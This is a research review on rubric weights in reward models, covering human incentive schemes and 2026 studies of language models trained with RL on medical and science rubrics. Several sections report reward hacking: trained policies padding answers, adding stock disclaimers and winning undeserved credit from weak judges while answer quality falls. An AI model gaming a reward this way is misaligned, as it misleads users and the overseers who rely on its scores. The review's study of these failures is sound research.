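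With several features, lowering every weight isn't always best. Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, finds that the most accurate score gives some features too little weight, to discourage people from distorting them, and others too much, to keep the score correct on average. In Ball's model, an intermediary computes the score and gives the decision maker only the total. A decision maker who saw the separate features would be tempted to use them fully, and the commitment problem would return.

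An easily changed feature sometimes deserves more weight. If people who can easily game it also tend to have the characteristic the designer is looking for, gaming is evidence of that characteristic. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, includes a simulation in which gaming slightly improves the predictions.

All of these models assume that gaming produces nothing useful, which is fair for the Kenyan experiment, since making extra calls doesn't raise anyone's income. But work on a rubric item can improve an answer, and when it does, the best weights in the effort model equal the true values. A rubric writer therefore has reason to give an easy item less weight when a policy can satisfy it without improving the answer, for example with a stock phrase, but not just because the item is easy.

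The discount also requires knowing how easy each feature is to change, and experts have only a rough idea. In the 2020 version, the researchers asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The difficulty of changing each feature, as implied by their answers, correlated 0.75 with the measured difficulty. But in the survey estimates in the 2026 appendix, calls are only 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, while the experiment had found them 14 times as hard. According to the researchers' model, weights based on the survey would capture about four-fifths of the available improvement for income under disclosure, and none of it for intelligence.

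### Points for family doctors

The Quality and Outcomes Framework, or QOF, resembles a rubric more closely. The UK health service introduced it in 2004 to pay general practices for good care, after negotiating the terms with the doctors' association. Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2012), in *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*, describe how it worked. The first version had 76 clinical indicators, such as vaccinating patients with diabetes against influenza, worth 550 points in total. For an average practice, each point was worth £75 in the first year and about £125 in the second. Practices earned points in proportion to the share of eligible patients who received the care, starting at 25% and stopping at an upper threshold between 50% and 90%.

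Practices quickly earned high scores under the incentive scheme. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) followed 148 English practices in *Effect of Financial Incentives on Incentivised and Non-Incentivised Clinical Activities*. For 22 of 23 rewarded activities, care improved faster in the scheme's first year than expected from earlier trends, then leveled off. Fleetcroft and colleagues report that practices earned 96% of the available points on average.

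The points were a poor guide to health benefits. Fleetcroft and colleagues found estimates of lives saved or healthy years gained for 28 indicators, which accounted for 41% of the payments. They checked whether the payment for treating one more percentage point of patients was higher where the expected benefit was larger. The rank correlation between payment and lives saved was 0.22 in the 2004 version and −0.03 in the 2006 version. For healthy years gained, it was 0.43 and 0.37. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but each was based on only 9 to 22 indicators. With nine indicators, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

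Payments for individual indicators were sometimes far out of proportion to their health benefits. In 2004 an average practice earned £3.75 for each extra percentage point of diabetic patients it vaccinated against influenza, and £42.50 for each extra percentage point whose blood pressure it controlled. By the study's estimates, the vaccinations would save 4.5 times as many lives. Controlling blood pressure takes much more work, which may explain the difference. *Socioeconomic inequalities in the quality of care for long-term conditions in England* describes the maximum payments as broadly reflecting expected effort rather than expected health gain. In the effort model, weights proportional to cost lead to equal effort on every item, including those worth little.

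It's harder to say that these weights did damage. Practices were so close to full marks that other positive weights might have led to much the same care, just as a policy that can meet every item would act much the same under other positive weights. The weights could still have affected what practices did first, or which patients they pursued after passing a threshold. No one varied the points at random, and Fleetcroft and colleagues compared payments with expected benefits but didn't observe what practices would have done under different payments.

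Care outside the scheme gives better evidence of harm. Doran and colleagues also followed 19 activities that earned no points. They found no overall change in the first year, but by the third year practices were doing these activities less often than expected from earlier trends. The researchers called the harm small, and quality in 2007 was still higher than in 2001. The most likely cause is that the scheme left these activities out, since changing the weights on the rewarded activities would not have paid practices for the other 19. But the scheme started everywhere at once, so the comparison depends on projecting trends from before 2004, and improvement might have slowed anyway as practices ran out of easy gains. The study also relied on medical records, and doctors may have kept better records of rewarded care.

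For some indicators, records were a poor measure of what doctors did. Coleman (2010), in *Do financial incentives for delivering health promotion counselling work?*, argues that payments for advising smokers to quit only made doctors more likely to record that they had given advice. This is like a judge crediting an item that a response doesn't meet, and giving the item more weight would only increase the reward for recording advice. Still, a doctor who starts recording advice they have always given isn't lying, and a rise in recorded advice doesn't distinguish them from a doctor who invents it.

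Practices could also raise their scores by excluding patients as unsuitable for a treatment. In 2005, exclusion rates on the indicators Fleetcroft and colleagues studied ranged from 1% to 25%. Doctors have good reason to exclude some patients, such as those who can't safely take a drug, and the rates don't show how many were excluded without a good reason.

### Other motives and fewer attempts

Many practices treated more patients than the upper threshold required, although the extra work earned no points. Doctors have professional standards and answer to patients who notice bad care, which gives them reasons to continue past full marks that a policy maximizing its rubric score lacks. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) examines an east London district where practices could leave the scheme without losing money. Of 36 practices, 29 left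 for a local scheme that promoted more holistic care, and measured performance fell by a small but statistically significant amount. The new scheme may have rewarded some of the same work, but the result fits the idea that doctors did much of it for reasons other than points.

The price of text messages, the time it took to make calls, and a maximum payment of about $10 limited how much people in Kenya did to raise their scores. A policy has no such expense or loss of time to limit it. It does bring habits from earlier training, and a penalty for drifting from the reference model can preserve them.

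People also have few chances to learn what works. A Kenyan participant had a week to respond to each offer, and a practice's payment depended on a year of care. GRPO scores a group of responses to a single prompt before each update, and the policy can learn from those scores without being given the weights. Secrecy kept most Kenyan participants from finding the rewarded behavior, but hiding the rubric from a policy wouldn't give the same protection if training still rewards its score.

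## What happens to rubric items when a model is trained on them

In two 2026 studies, training language models on medical rubrics raised their rubric scores, but judges that compared whole answers without a rubric mostly preferred the untrained model. The studies explain this differently, and the explanation affects whether better weights would help. They may not help if the judge makes mistakes or the rubric leaves something out, but they might if the trained model neglects valuable items because others are easier.

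### Credit for items a response doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. In each subject, the researchers trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same responses on the same items. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of items and the strong judge on 92%.

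Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items that the training judge had started to credit since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credit was undeserved. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern under the weak judge.

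A third of the undeserved credits went to responses that supplied only one of the two things an item asked for. About a fifth went to responses that were on topic but didn't make the specific claim required. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

The effects also appeared on HealthBench, a test of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.21. With the weak judge, the policy reached 0.29 at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.32 and stayed close to that score.

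### What an accurate judge can't fix

Training with the strong judge did not make the policy's answers better overall. The panel compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities without using the rubric. Training raised completeness from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8, and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9. The instructions may have contributed to this result, since the panel had to count false claims and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favors the untrained model's style.

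Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify almost 13,000 rubric items to find out what the rubrics rewarded. *Presence-based* items reward a response for including something. *Absence-based* items check that the response is correct or avoids something undesirable. The table shows how often responses met each kind of item before and after training.

| Kind of item | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
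|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists of symptoms, drugs and so on | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific factual statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based items** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
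| **All absence-based items** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Disclaimers such as "consult your doctor" rose by 35 points with 8.4% of the weight. Specific statements, with almost half of the weight, rose by 12.5 points, so the largest gains were not on the items with the most weight. The effort model predicts this pattern if disclaimers are much easier to produce. The policy also lost little reward by neglecting absence-based items. The decline on those items lowered the average reward by 0.2 points, while the gain on presence-based items raised it by about 13.

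The answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared saved versions of the policy on the same prompts. Versions that met more presence-based items wrote longer answers (a correlation of 0.53) with more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to how many of these items an answer met, so the number of errors seems to have grown with the amount of text. Meeting absence-based items was unrelated to length.

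These correlations don't establish that presence-based items caused the decline. Length, errors and rubric scores could all rise during training for separate reasons, and the researchers didn't train on a rubric with a different balance of items. They also tested the same policy on HealthBench, where absence-based items carry 22.5% of the weight, and found a milder conflict between the panel's preferences with and without the rubric. Among prompts with a clear winner in both conditions, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% with the rubric and the untrained model on 57% without it. On the original prompts, the figures were 86% and 82%.

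Even when a single response can meet every item, weights can still influence which items the policy learns if training ends far from that response. When the researchers put the full rubric into the untrained model's instructions for medical prompts, the items that all three panel models credited carried 75% of the weight, up from 25% without the rubric. A single response could therefore meet most of a rubric, but training with the weak judge never raised this figure above 38%.

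The panel is itself a stand-in for experts. On a separate set of medical and science answers, its members agreed with experts' verdicts about as well as human graders agree with one another in similar work. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

### More coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a larger reversal in newer models, in all three runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the judge. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the answers on two sets of HealthBench items. *Coverage* is the score on items written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on 34 general items that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral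 clearly.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers repeated the runs, saving the policy along the way, and found that most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps. In the 8-billion-parameter version, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

One test conversation consisted of the sentence "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' items. One of these items requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

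Trained answers were about four times as long as untrained ones, so length might explain the drop in appropriateness. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1. Length could still be part of the cause, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. A penalty for drifting from the original model helped only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. Appropriateness was 27.9 at $\beta=0.01$ and recovered to 49.3 at $\beta=0.04$, where coverage was only 28.4.

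The researchers also trained a model to imitate responses from RubricHub, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. This raised appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to 35.1. Picking the best of six optimizes the score far less than reinforcement learning does, so the result is consistent with the idea that a rubric can help in mild selection but do harm under strong optimization. But the scores may have risen simply because a better model wrote the responses.

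The size of the loss depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell from 78.0 to 69.8 when scored by a model from the same family as the training judge, and from 33.7 to 14.4 when scored by GPT-5.6-luna. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians on these items nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect), though it did worse on items about how complex a response should be. No physicians graded the trained policies' answers.

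### Equal reward at unequal cost

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the collapse to the weighted sum, in which a reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as the right triage decision and is far easier to produce.

The researchers tested part of this explanation before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and had the training judge score them again. The table gives the average change in reward on a 100-point scale.

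| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add relevant material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
| Name something from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Meet an item partly | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Paraphrasing shouldn't change the reward, so differences of about a point could be noise. By this measure, deleting the most important advice barely lowers the reward. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice and mentions one more rubric item gains about 6 points.

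The table supports half of the explanation by showing that the reward gives points for naming things and barely penalizes a serious omission. Useful added material earns three times as many points as a bare mention, so training would favor bare mentions only if they were much easier for the policy to produce. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred how hard each change is to learn and didn't measure it.

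Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important faults, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the practice of summing separate items. The latter paper's main evidence is that grouping the same medical items, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, whereas reweighting them recovered none. Both explanations can be true. Some of the physicians' items penalize burying advice in a long answer. Few training items mention this fault, and no way of combining the training items can fully replace a missing one.

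### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The same method had different effects in other subjects. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a separate policy for each subject and graded 200 answers from each on four general questions. These asked whether the answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, avoided unhelpful or repeated material, and separated well-supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns of the table show how often each judge, without seeing a rubric, preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and pairs where the verdict depended on which answer came first.

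| Subject | Change in quality | Reward for naming something | Reward for added material | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 | 0% | 1% |

Quality fell most in medicine, where merely naming things raised the reward most, but it also fell in science, where doing so did not raise the reward. Science items tend to require work such as deriving a threshold energy, and a bare mention left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. The researchers attribute the fall in science to correct but unrequested material.

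That account doesn't explain the writing results. Writing rubrics rewarded added material almost as much as medical rubrics did, yet the trained policy's writing improved on the general questions, and both judges preferred it almost every time. The researchers don't identify the reason. The rubrics also differ in form, with 7.5 items per question in science and 27 to 32 in the other subjects. With only four subjects, we can't tell whether the subject or the rubric's form makes the difference.

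In science, the two judges disagreed about which model was better. Out of 300 pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 and the untrained model in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 and the trained policy in 15, and reached no stable preference in the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did detect the padding when it graded redundancy separately. At most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. It evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the length. That tradeoff might suit someone surveying a field better than someone with a quick question, so the science result depends partly on what the answer is for.

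Training on a rubric doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on about 320 prompts that test how well a model follows complicated instructions, each with around seven expert-curated items. The average score on other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while responses became a third shorter. Items on style, phrasing and format improved most, and some items on content and facts remained unmet.

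### Do items stop moving together?

The flat maximum effect depends on items being positively correlated across responses. No published study appears to report the correlations among individual rubric items before and after training. The claim that training removes these correlations is inferred from the scores of different groups of items diverging, as those of presence-based and absence-based items did in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs.

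Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) followed such groups most closely in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts from RubricHub and had GPT-5.4 sort the rubric items into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style. The total score kept rising, but the score for communication style stalled, and scores on items about conciseness fell steadily. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test that compares answers in pairs, rose from 62% before training to a peak of 71%, then averaged 67% over the last third of training.

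Xia and colleagues also used regression to remove the part of each group's score that was predictable from the other groups' scores. The remainder fell for both factual reliability and communication style. This shows that those two groups lagged behind the rest, but not that the correlations between groups changed.

Training can move the average scores on two rubric items in opposite directions without changing the correlation between them. Suppose it raises the share of answers that mention fluids from 30% to 70% and lowers the share that judge a fever's urgency correctly from 50% to 45%. Answers that mention fluids might still be more likely to get the urgency right. That depends on how many answers do both, which can't be worked out from the two averages.

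*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of how items depend on one another. It adapts a method for scoring exams, which assumes that each response has a single underlying quality and that better responses are more likely to meet every item. This quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of items. When a single quality explains most of the dependence, weights matter little on a fixed set of responses. But a measurement taken at one point in time can't show whether the dependence weakens as training continues.

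Other researchers have tracked correlations during training, but between whole rewards rather than individual rubric items. In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a rubric score with other rewards, such as one for short answers, and noted that the relationship among them "continuously shifts as the policy evolves". They plotted the average absolute correlation, which wouldn't show a change from positive to negative. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) logged the correlations among two to four rewards while training a small model to use software tools. Those rewards rose and fell together largely by design, because an inaccurate response also lost its credit for format and length.

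Some training runs already produce the data for the missing measurement. *MatrixReward* (2026) sets weights using correlations between rubric items, which it calculates over the policy's current responses. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) also sets weights using estimates of how item scores vary together. Researchers who use such methods could save the correlations at each step and publish them.

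A proper test would take one set of prompts and generate many responses to each from the policy before, during and after training. Groups of eight are too small because all the responses often get the same verdict on an item, and a correlation can't be calculated without variation. Yazdani and colleagues found that this happened to 52% to 81% of items in a group. A strong judge that played no part in training would grade every item. The researchers would calculate correlations separately for each prompt, because pooling prompts would mix the effects of training with differences in difficulty. Mahmoud and colleagues found that pooling hid the link between rubric scores and false claims.

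The test would also have to allow for items that nearly every response meets. If 95% of responses meet one item and 50% meet another, the correlation between the two can't exceed 0.23. Correlations would therefore fall as the model learned to meet the easy items almost every time, even if good responses still tended to do well on everything. Comparing each correlation with its highest possible value would separate this effect from a real weakening of the link between items. Comparing the trained model's responses with equally high-scoring responses from the untrained model would show how much of any drop comes from selecting on a total score.

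Finally, the researchers could rescore each batch of responses with expert weights and equal weights. If the two sets of scores correlated 0.98 before training and much less afterward, training would have removed the agreement that the flat maximum effect predicts. Even if they still correlated 0.98, the weights could have influenced which responses the policy learned to write, and the researchers could only find that out by comparing separate training runs with different weights.

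## Training runs that change only the weights

The most direct way to learn whether weights matter is to train the same model twice on the same prompts and items, changing only the weights. Several 2026 papers include this comparison or one close to it, usually as a side check on another method. Most report small differences, but the papers vary in how much the weights changed and in whether either set of weights produced a good model.

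### Tripling the critical items

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the cleanest comparison. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics had cut appropriateness, the score on the physicians' general items, by 28 points, and the researchers checked whether better weights would prevent the drop. They tripled the weight of items tagged as critical, which made up 13.5% of the total. They set the weight to 0 for formatting items (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%), and to −1 for items that called for needless tests (2.6%). The items' wording and number stayed the same, and the reward was still a weighted sum of separate verdicts.

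Over three runs, appropriateness averaged 25.3 (standard deviation 1.5) with the new weights and 26.0 (standard deviation 2.2) with the old. Coverage was 32.0 with the new weights and 32.1 with the old. Answers grew slightly longer, from 11,700 characters to 12,400. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the effect on appropriateness is about −5 to +4 points. Reweighting could therefore have helped a little, but it didn't come close to reversing the drop.

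The change in weights was sizable. If every item had started with a weight of 1, the critical items' share of the positive weight would have risen from 13.5% to 38%. On a fixed set of responses with uncorrelated items, scores under the old and new weights would correlate at only 0.75. With thirty items where every pair correlates at 0.2, Rozeboom's formula gives a correlation of 0.96.

Coverage and appropriateness are both totals, so they don't show whether the policy met more of the critical items. It may have met more of those and done worse on others. The researchers also made four changes at once, so the effect of one could have offset the effect of another.

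### Raising the weight of things to avoid

Absence-based items carry only 8.6% of the weight in these medical rubrics, so an obvious remedy for padded answers is to increase that weight. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eat Your Precision*, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts. Their training judge identified the absence-based items and increased their weights. Its instructions allowed it to give an item several times the rubric's highest weight if violating that item would make the answer untrustworthy.

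The table compares this with ordinary training and with a version that added two general items, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct. Precision is the share of an answer's sentences that GPT-5.4 rated both necessary and correct. The last two columns show how often GPT-5.4 chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's when judging without a rubric.

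| Training reward | Precision | Trained model preferred, RubricHub | Trained model preferred, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46.6% | – | – |
| Original weights | 25.5% | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Absence-based items raised | 24.2% | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Two general items added | 27.6% | 4.3% | 18.5% |

Reweighting helped a little on one test and not on the other, and answers remained almost four times as long as the untrained model's. With 1,391 test prompts, the rise from 3.1% to 8.5% is too large to come from the choice of prompts. It could still come from chance differences between training runs, because the results don't show how much scores vary across runs. Either way, the trained model lost most of its comparisons. The researchers' own method, which adds precision to the reward, raised the RubricHub figure to 68.0%.

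It is also unclear how much the weights increased. Tripling the weight of every absence-based item would raise their share of the total only to about 22%, and matching the total weight of the presence-based items would take more than a tenfold increase. The judge also set new weights for each response, partly according to how much damage a violation had done. Two responses to the same prompt could therefore get different rewards for identical verdicts, so the comparison is a poor test of what heavier fixed weights would do.

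### Small changes and changes to zero

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained tool-using models to refuse harmful tasks and carry out legitimate ones. Its rubrics group items under four headings: tool choice, tool inputs, safety of the final response, and helpfulness. In one version, a language model set the headings' weights separately for each task, while in the other, all tasks of the same type shared fixed weights. The fixed weights for harmful tasks were 3.0 for tool choice, 0.5 for inputs, 2.5 for response safety and 0 for helpfulness.

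The researchers compared fixed and generated weights on three models. Models trained with fixed weights scored between 0.1 and 3.0 points higher on safety, and between 1.0 points lower and 0.8 points higher on a test of ordinary tool use. The researchers had used this comparison to help choose the fixed weights, which gives those weights an advantage. They don't report how much the scores varied across runs. They also don't report how far the generated weights differed from the fixed ones, so the results could be similar because the weights were.

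Removing a heading is an extreme weight change, equivalent to setting its weight to zero, and it made much more difference. The complete rubric gave a safety score of 84.1. Removing response safety, which had 42% of the weight on harmful tasks, lowered that score by 12.0 points, and removing tool choice, which had 50%, lowered it by 5.7. Removing the heading for inputs, which had only 8%, raised safety by 6.2 points and lowered the tool-use score by 3.8. Harmful tasks made up 85% of the training set, so a heading's share of the weight was a poor guide to its influence.

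Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, tested weights closer to ordinary expert weights. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write its own rubric before answering. Each rubric contained hard rules, such as a word limit, and broader principles, such as being helpful. Hard rules normally counted twice as much as principles. Weighting them equally lowered the score from 65.6 to 64.7 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and from 24.8 to 24.5 on IFBench, a harder test. These differences are about five prompts on IFEval and one on IFBench, and could easily be noise.

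The same researchers also varied a weight across its whole range in a reward that combined how well an answer met the rubric supplied with the training data and how well it met the model's own rubric. The middle column of the table shows the average score on three tests of following instructions, which was 53.2 before reinforcement learning. The last column shows how accurately another model judged answers using rubrics that the trained model wrote.

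| Share of the rubric reward from the model's own rubric | Following instructions | Judging with its rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| 37.5% | 57.1 | not given |
| 50% | 57.1 | not given |
| 62.5% | 57.9 | 73.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 68.1 |

The middle column looks like a flat maximum, because each rubric alone and every mixture of the two improved the model by about the same amount. But these are weights on two whole scores that probably agree on most answers, so the result is weaker evidence about weights on conflicting items. The last column drops by 6.5 points from top to bottom, so the weights did affect the rubrics, an effect that a researcher who measured only the answers would have missed.

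The scores were also less flat for the smaller model. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 39.6 on IFEval and IFBench when trained only on the supplied rubric, and 43.2 when trained only on its own rubric. The larger model averaged 44.0 and 45.3.

### Weights that move during training

Fixed weights can't respond to what a policy has already learned. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, therefore adjusted weights between stages of training on medical tasks. They pooled items of similar importance and measured how often the policy failed each group. If a group's failure rate was $L_g$ and the average over groups was $\bar L$, they updated the group's adjustment $\tau_g$ by

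$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g+\eta\,(L_g-\bar L)$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. An item's weight was its original weight multiplied by $e^{\tau_g}$, so items the policy often missed gained weight. Limits on the adjustments kept an optional item from outweighing an essential one.

The method also rewrote unclear items. Freezing both the weights and the wording lowered the score by 3.17 points on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and by 4.40 on questions about dental X-rays. Freezing only one of them lowered it less. Wording mattered more on HealthBench-Hard, and weights mattered more on the X-rays. If the two effects add up, adjusting the weights raised the X-ray score by more than 2.2 points. This is the best evidence among these studies that choosing weights well can help, but it comes from one run per setting.

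The benefit may come from changing the weights at the right time. Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B from the start with the final rubric held fixed, and it scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.6 for ordinary training on the initial rubric and 13.0 for the full method. An expert who knew the final weights and wording in advance would have gained nothing by using them throughout. Fan and Yoon suggest that the policy may learn something different from requirements emphasized late in training when they are applied from the beginning.

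Yang and colleagues changed the weights at random by removing about 30% or 50% of a rubric's items from the reward at each training step. They removed the same items for every response to a prompt. Every item was equally likely to be removed, so the weights changed from step to step without favoring any item overall. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics and compared the average scores a stronger judge gave them on other tests late in training.

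Random removal raised this score by up to 7.0 points in eleven of twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. The reward on the full training rubric changed by at most 1.5 points. Large random changes in weights therefore had little effect on the training score but did affect the quality of answers on new kinds of prompts. Peak scores were mostly similar with and without removal, and the gain came mainly from a smaller decline after the peak. The researchers attribute this smaller decline to the policy being less able to rely on any single item.

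A requirement that appears in three near-duplicate items may have three times the weight its author intended. If each item has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that removing similar items as a block further improved the stronger judge's scores.

They also tried a reweighting method called POW3R, which gives more weight to items whose verdicts vary most among the responses to a prompt. When they used it instead of random removal on the medical rubrics, the model scored lower than with ordinary training. So deliberate reweighting can do worse than leaving the weights alone, even when it favors the items that best separate high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones.

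### Why a heavier weight may have no effect

GRPO compares responses within a group, so extra weight on a critical item has no effect when no response in the group meets that item. The table shows the advantage each kind of response gets in an invented group of eight. Four responses mention fluids, an item with a weight of 1, and four do not. In the last two columns, one of the responses that do not mention fluids meets the critical item, which is judging the urgency correctly.

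| Response | None judges urgency correctly, any weight | One does, weight 1 | One does, weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges urgency correctly | – | +0.77 | +2.29 |
| Mentions fluids | +1.00 | +0.77 | +0.13 |
| Neither | −1.00 | −1.29 | −0.94 |

When the group contains one correct judgment of urgency, tripling the weight makes training reinforce that judgment far more than the mention of fluids. When the group contains none, training reinforces only the mention of fluids, however important the expert considers urgency.

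If a policy meets an item in 1% of its responses, a group of eight responses has only an 8% chance of including at least one success. The chance rises to 34% if the policy meets the item in 5% of its responses, and to 83% at 20%. Weights also cancel if only one item varies within a group, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. They affect the advantages only when at least two items separate the responses in different ways.

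This explanation is plausible for the medical runs, since Yazdani and colleagues found that items often get the same verdict across a whole group, but no one has tested it on those runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that 63% to 66% of groups had identical rewards when the judge gave a single verdict on the whole rubric. Neither finding shows how often the tripled critical items varied. POW3R's result also suggests that moving weight toward items that vary is not enough to improve answers.

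A judge's mistakes can also reduce the effect of a heavier weight. Fan and Yoon removed everything an item required from 1,000 responses, then had the training judges rescore them. GPT-4o-mini still credited the item 82% of the time. When they deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, it credited the item 93% of the time. The required content thus changed the chance of credit by only 11 percentage points. For GPT-5.4-mini, the gap was 25 points.

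An item's effective weight is its assigned weight times this kind of gap, so tripling the weight of an item with a gap of 0.11 gives it only as much influence as a clearer item with a gap of 0.33 and a weight of 1. It also triples the reward for each mistaken credit. Fan and Yoon give the example of an item that says an answer "considers the patient's location" when it should require the answer to ask for the location. A response that merely mentions regional differences earns the credit, whatever the item's weight. Their deletion test measured the judges' errors directly, but no one has tested whether such errors caused the null result from tripling critical items.

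*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether the original items had omitted the problem by adding one item to every medical rubric. The new item required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and it had between 17% and 33% of the new total weight, depending on the prompt. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 over three runs, and coverage did not fall. Raising the critical items to about 38% of the weight had produced no such gain.

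The new item checks nearly the same thing as the physicians' items, so some improvement was likely. It also mainly penalized length. The judge marked it unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers. This rose to 82% after the researchers added terms from the rubric, but only to 57% after they deleted the key sentence. The result supports the idea that the original rubric did not fully cover padding, and that reweighting its items could not directly penalize the part it missed.

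### Do the null results contradict the effort model?

The effort model predicts that tripling an item's weight will increase the effort put into it, but not that the policy will stop putting effort into easy items. If a critical item takes nine times as much effort as any other, tripling its weight with total effort unchanged raises the effort on it from 0.11 units to about 0.35, while effort on each ordinary item stays close to 1.

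The policy would triple its effort on the critical items and still pad its answers. If padding causes most of the loss in appropriateness, appropriateness would improve little under this model. Equal effort on critical and ordinary items would require a weight of 9, which would give the critical items 65% of the positive weight. Under these assumptions, a change in weights that looks drastic to an expert is still too small to equalize the policy's effort.

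A different explanation fits the instruction-following results. A response can often obey a word limit and also be helpful, so a policy can learn to satisfy both kinds of item whether hard rules count the same as other items or twice as much. In medical training, the best coverage score under either weighting was far below 100, so the weights could still have strongly affected which items the policy learned.

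The results from Loye and colleagues also fit the effort model. Their fixed and generated weights performed similarly, while setting weights to zero sometimes changed behavior a lot. We would expect this from McClelland's curves if the two weighting schemes pointed in roughly the same direction. The results don't show that every sensible weighting lies on the flat part of the curve, because the generated weights may have been close to the fixed ones.

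The medical rubrics most likely have a low plateau, meaning a range of weights that all give similarly poor results. Two substantially different weightings gave nearly the same appropriateness, less than half of the untrained model's. Adding one item improved it, so the result was far from the best attainable. Two weightings can't establish how wide the plateau is. The plateaus were better in the tests on tool use and following instructions, where training improved the models under each weighting, but those tests changed the weights less or varied only how two rubric scores combine.

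### An experiment that could settle it

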